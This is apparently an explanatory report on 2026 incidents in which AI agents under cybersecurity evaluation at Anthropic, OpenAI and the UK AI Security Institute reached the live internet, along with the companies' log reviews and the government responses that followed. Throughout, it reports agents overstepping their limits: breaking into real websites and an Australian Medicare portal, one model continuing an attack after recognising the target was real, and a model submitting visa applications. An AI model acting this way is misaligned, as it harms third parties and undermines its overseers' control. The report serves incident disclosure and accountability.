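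After another company's failure, Anthropic began checking its own runs for the same fault on 23 July. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and had identified all three incidents by the next. A spot check would probably have missed them, because a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six runs involved.

The cause was different from OpenAI's. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other and left the internet connection open, so Claude got online without breaking out of a sandbox. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, so Claude at first treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. Anthropic looked for any run in which Claude had got online. If it had looked only for the flaw that OpenAI's agents had used, it would have found nothing.

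The search also helped expose a problem at Irregular, a supplier Anthropic shared with OpenAI. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet from a misconfigured test, and that one had broken into a real website whose name matched a fictional target. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 4 August, along with a separate case at the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests AI models. The institute had deliberately given agents internet access but hadn't told them clearly how they could use it. It found 19 events in which agents went beyond the test, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. That evaluation started on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's first disclosure. OpenAI promised to review how it works with outside testers.

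Anthropic's search was limited too, because it covered only cybersecurity evaluations. It couldn't have found the visa applications that one of the company's models had submitted to the State Department, some of them in May. A search for any unauthorised action on a real website would have taken longer but could have found them.

Anthropic also widened its explanation. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, though one model had continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. On 31 August, it blamed both operational security and the models' behaviour. Its response went much further than closing the open connection. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company set new rules for outside testers and moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security.

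OpenAI's own search took until mid-August to produce its most controversial result. While reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs, the company found that one of its models had got into Australian government systems on 18 June, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It told the government on 10 September, in an email to a public inbox, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). When OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the affected agency still didn't know about the intrusion. OpenAI said that it had wanted to finish investigating first, but should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

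It isn't clear how serious the Australian case was. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reports that the site's archived code directed visitors to a part of the system that required no login. The agent may have followed that direction rather than broken in. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs, so outsiders couldn't tell which had happened.

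A company that searches its old logs therefore needs a rule for telling the people affected. Otherwise, a wider search can leave it with more and more incidents that only it knows about. Outsiders may also discover these incidents. The AI Incident Database records that on 25 September researchers at Parse published their own reconstruction of the agents' activity, and that OpenAI called the reconstruction consistent with activity it was already investigating.

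Anthropic urged other AI companies to carry out similar reviews, but neither Google nor Meta appears to have published one. Before the incident, Google had tested a prototype that monitored about a million tasks by coding agents, according to WinBuzzer's *Google DeepMind Tests AI Controls on One Million Agent Tasks* (2026). That work could help Google catch future incidents, but it doesn't show whether the company reviewed its past cybersecurity evaluations after July. Google and Meta may have done so privately and found nothing, or found something and not disclosed it.

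### Government investigations

CyberScoop reported that in August, 15 US state attorneys general asked OpenAI for more details about the Hugging Face incident, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate on the incident and similar patterns across the industry. Australia responded to the Medicare case with a task force and a parliamentary inquiry, and the government considered referring it to the police.

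The European Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models, so they went beyond the particular faults that let the agents escape.

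As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, but the AI Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. Officials may argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. If the exemption covers these tests, the Commission may have little power to decide how widely either company must repair its test environments.
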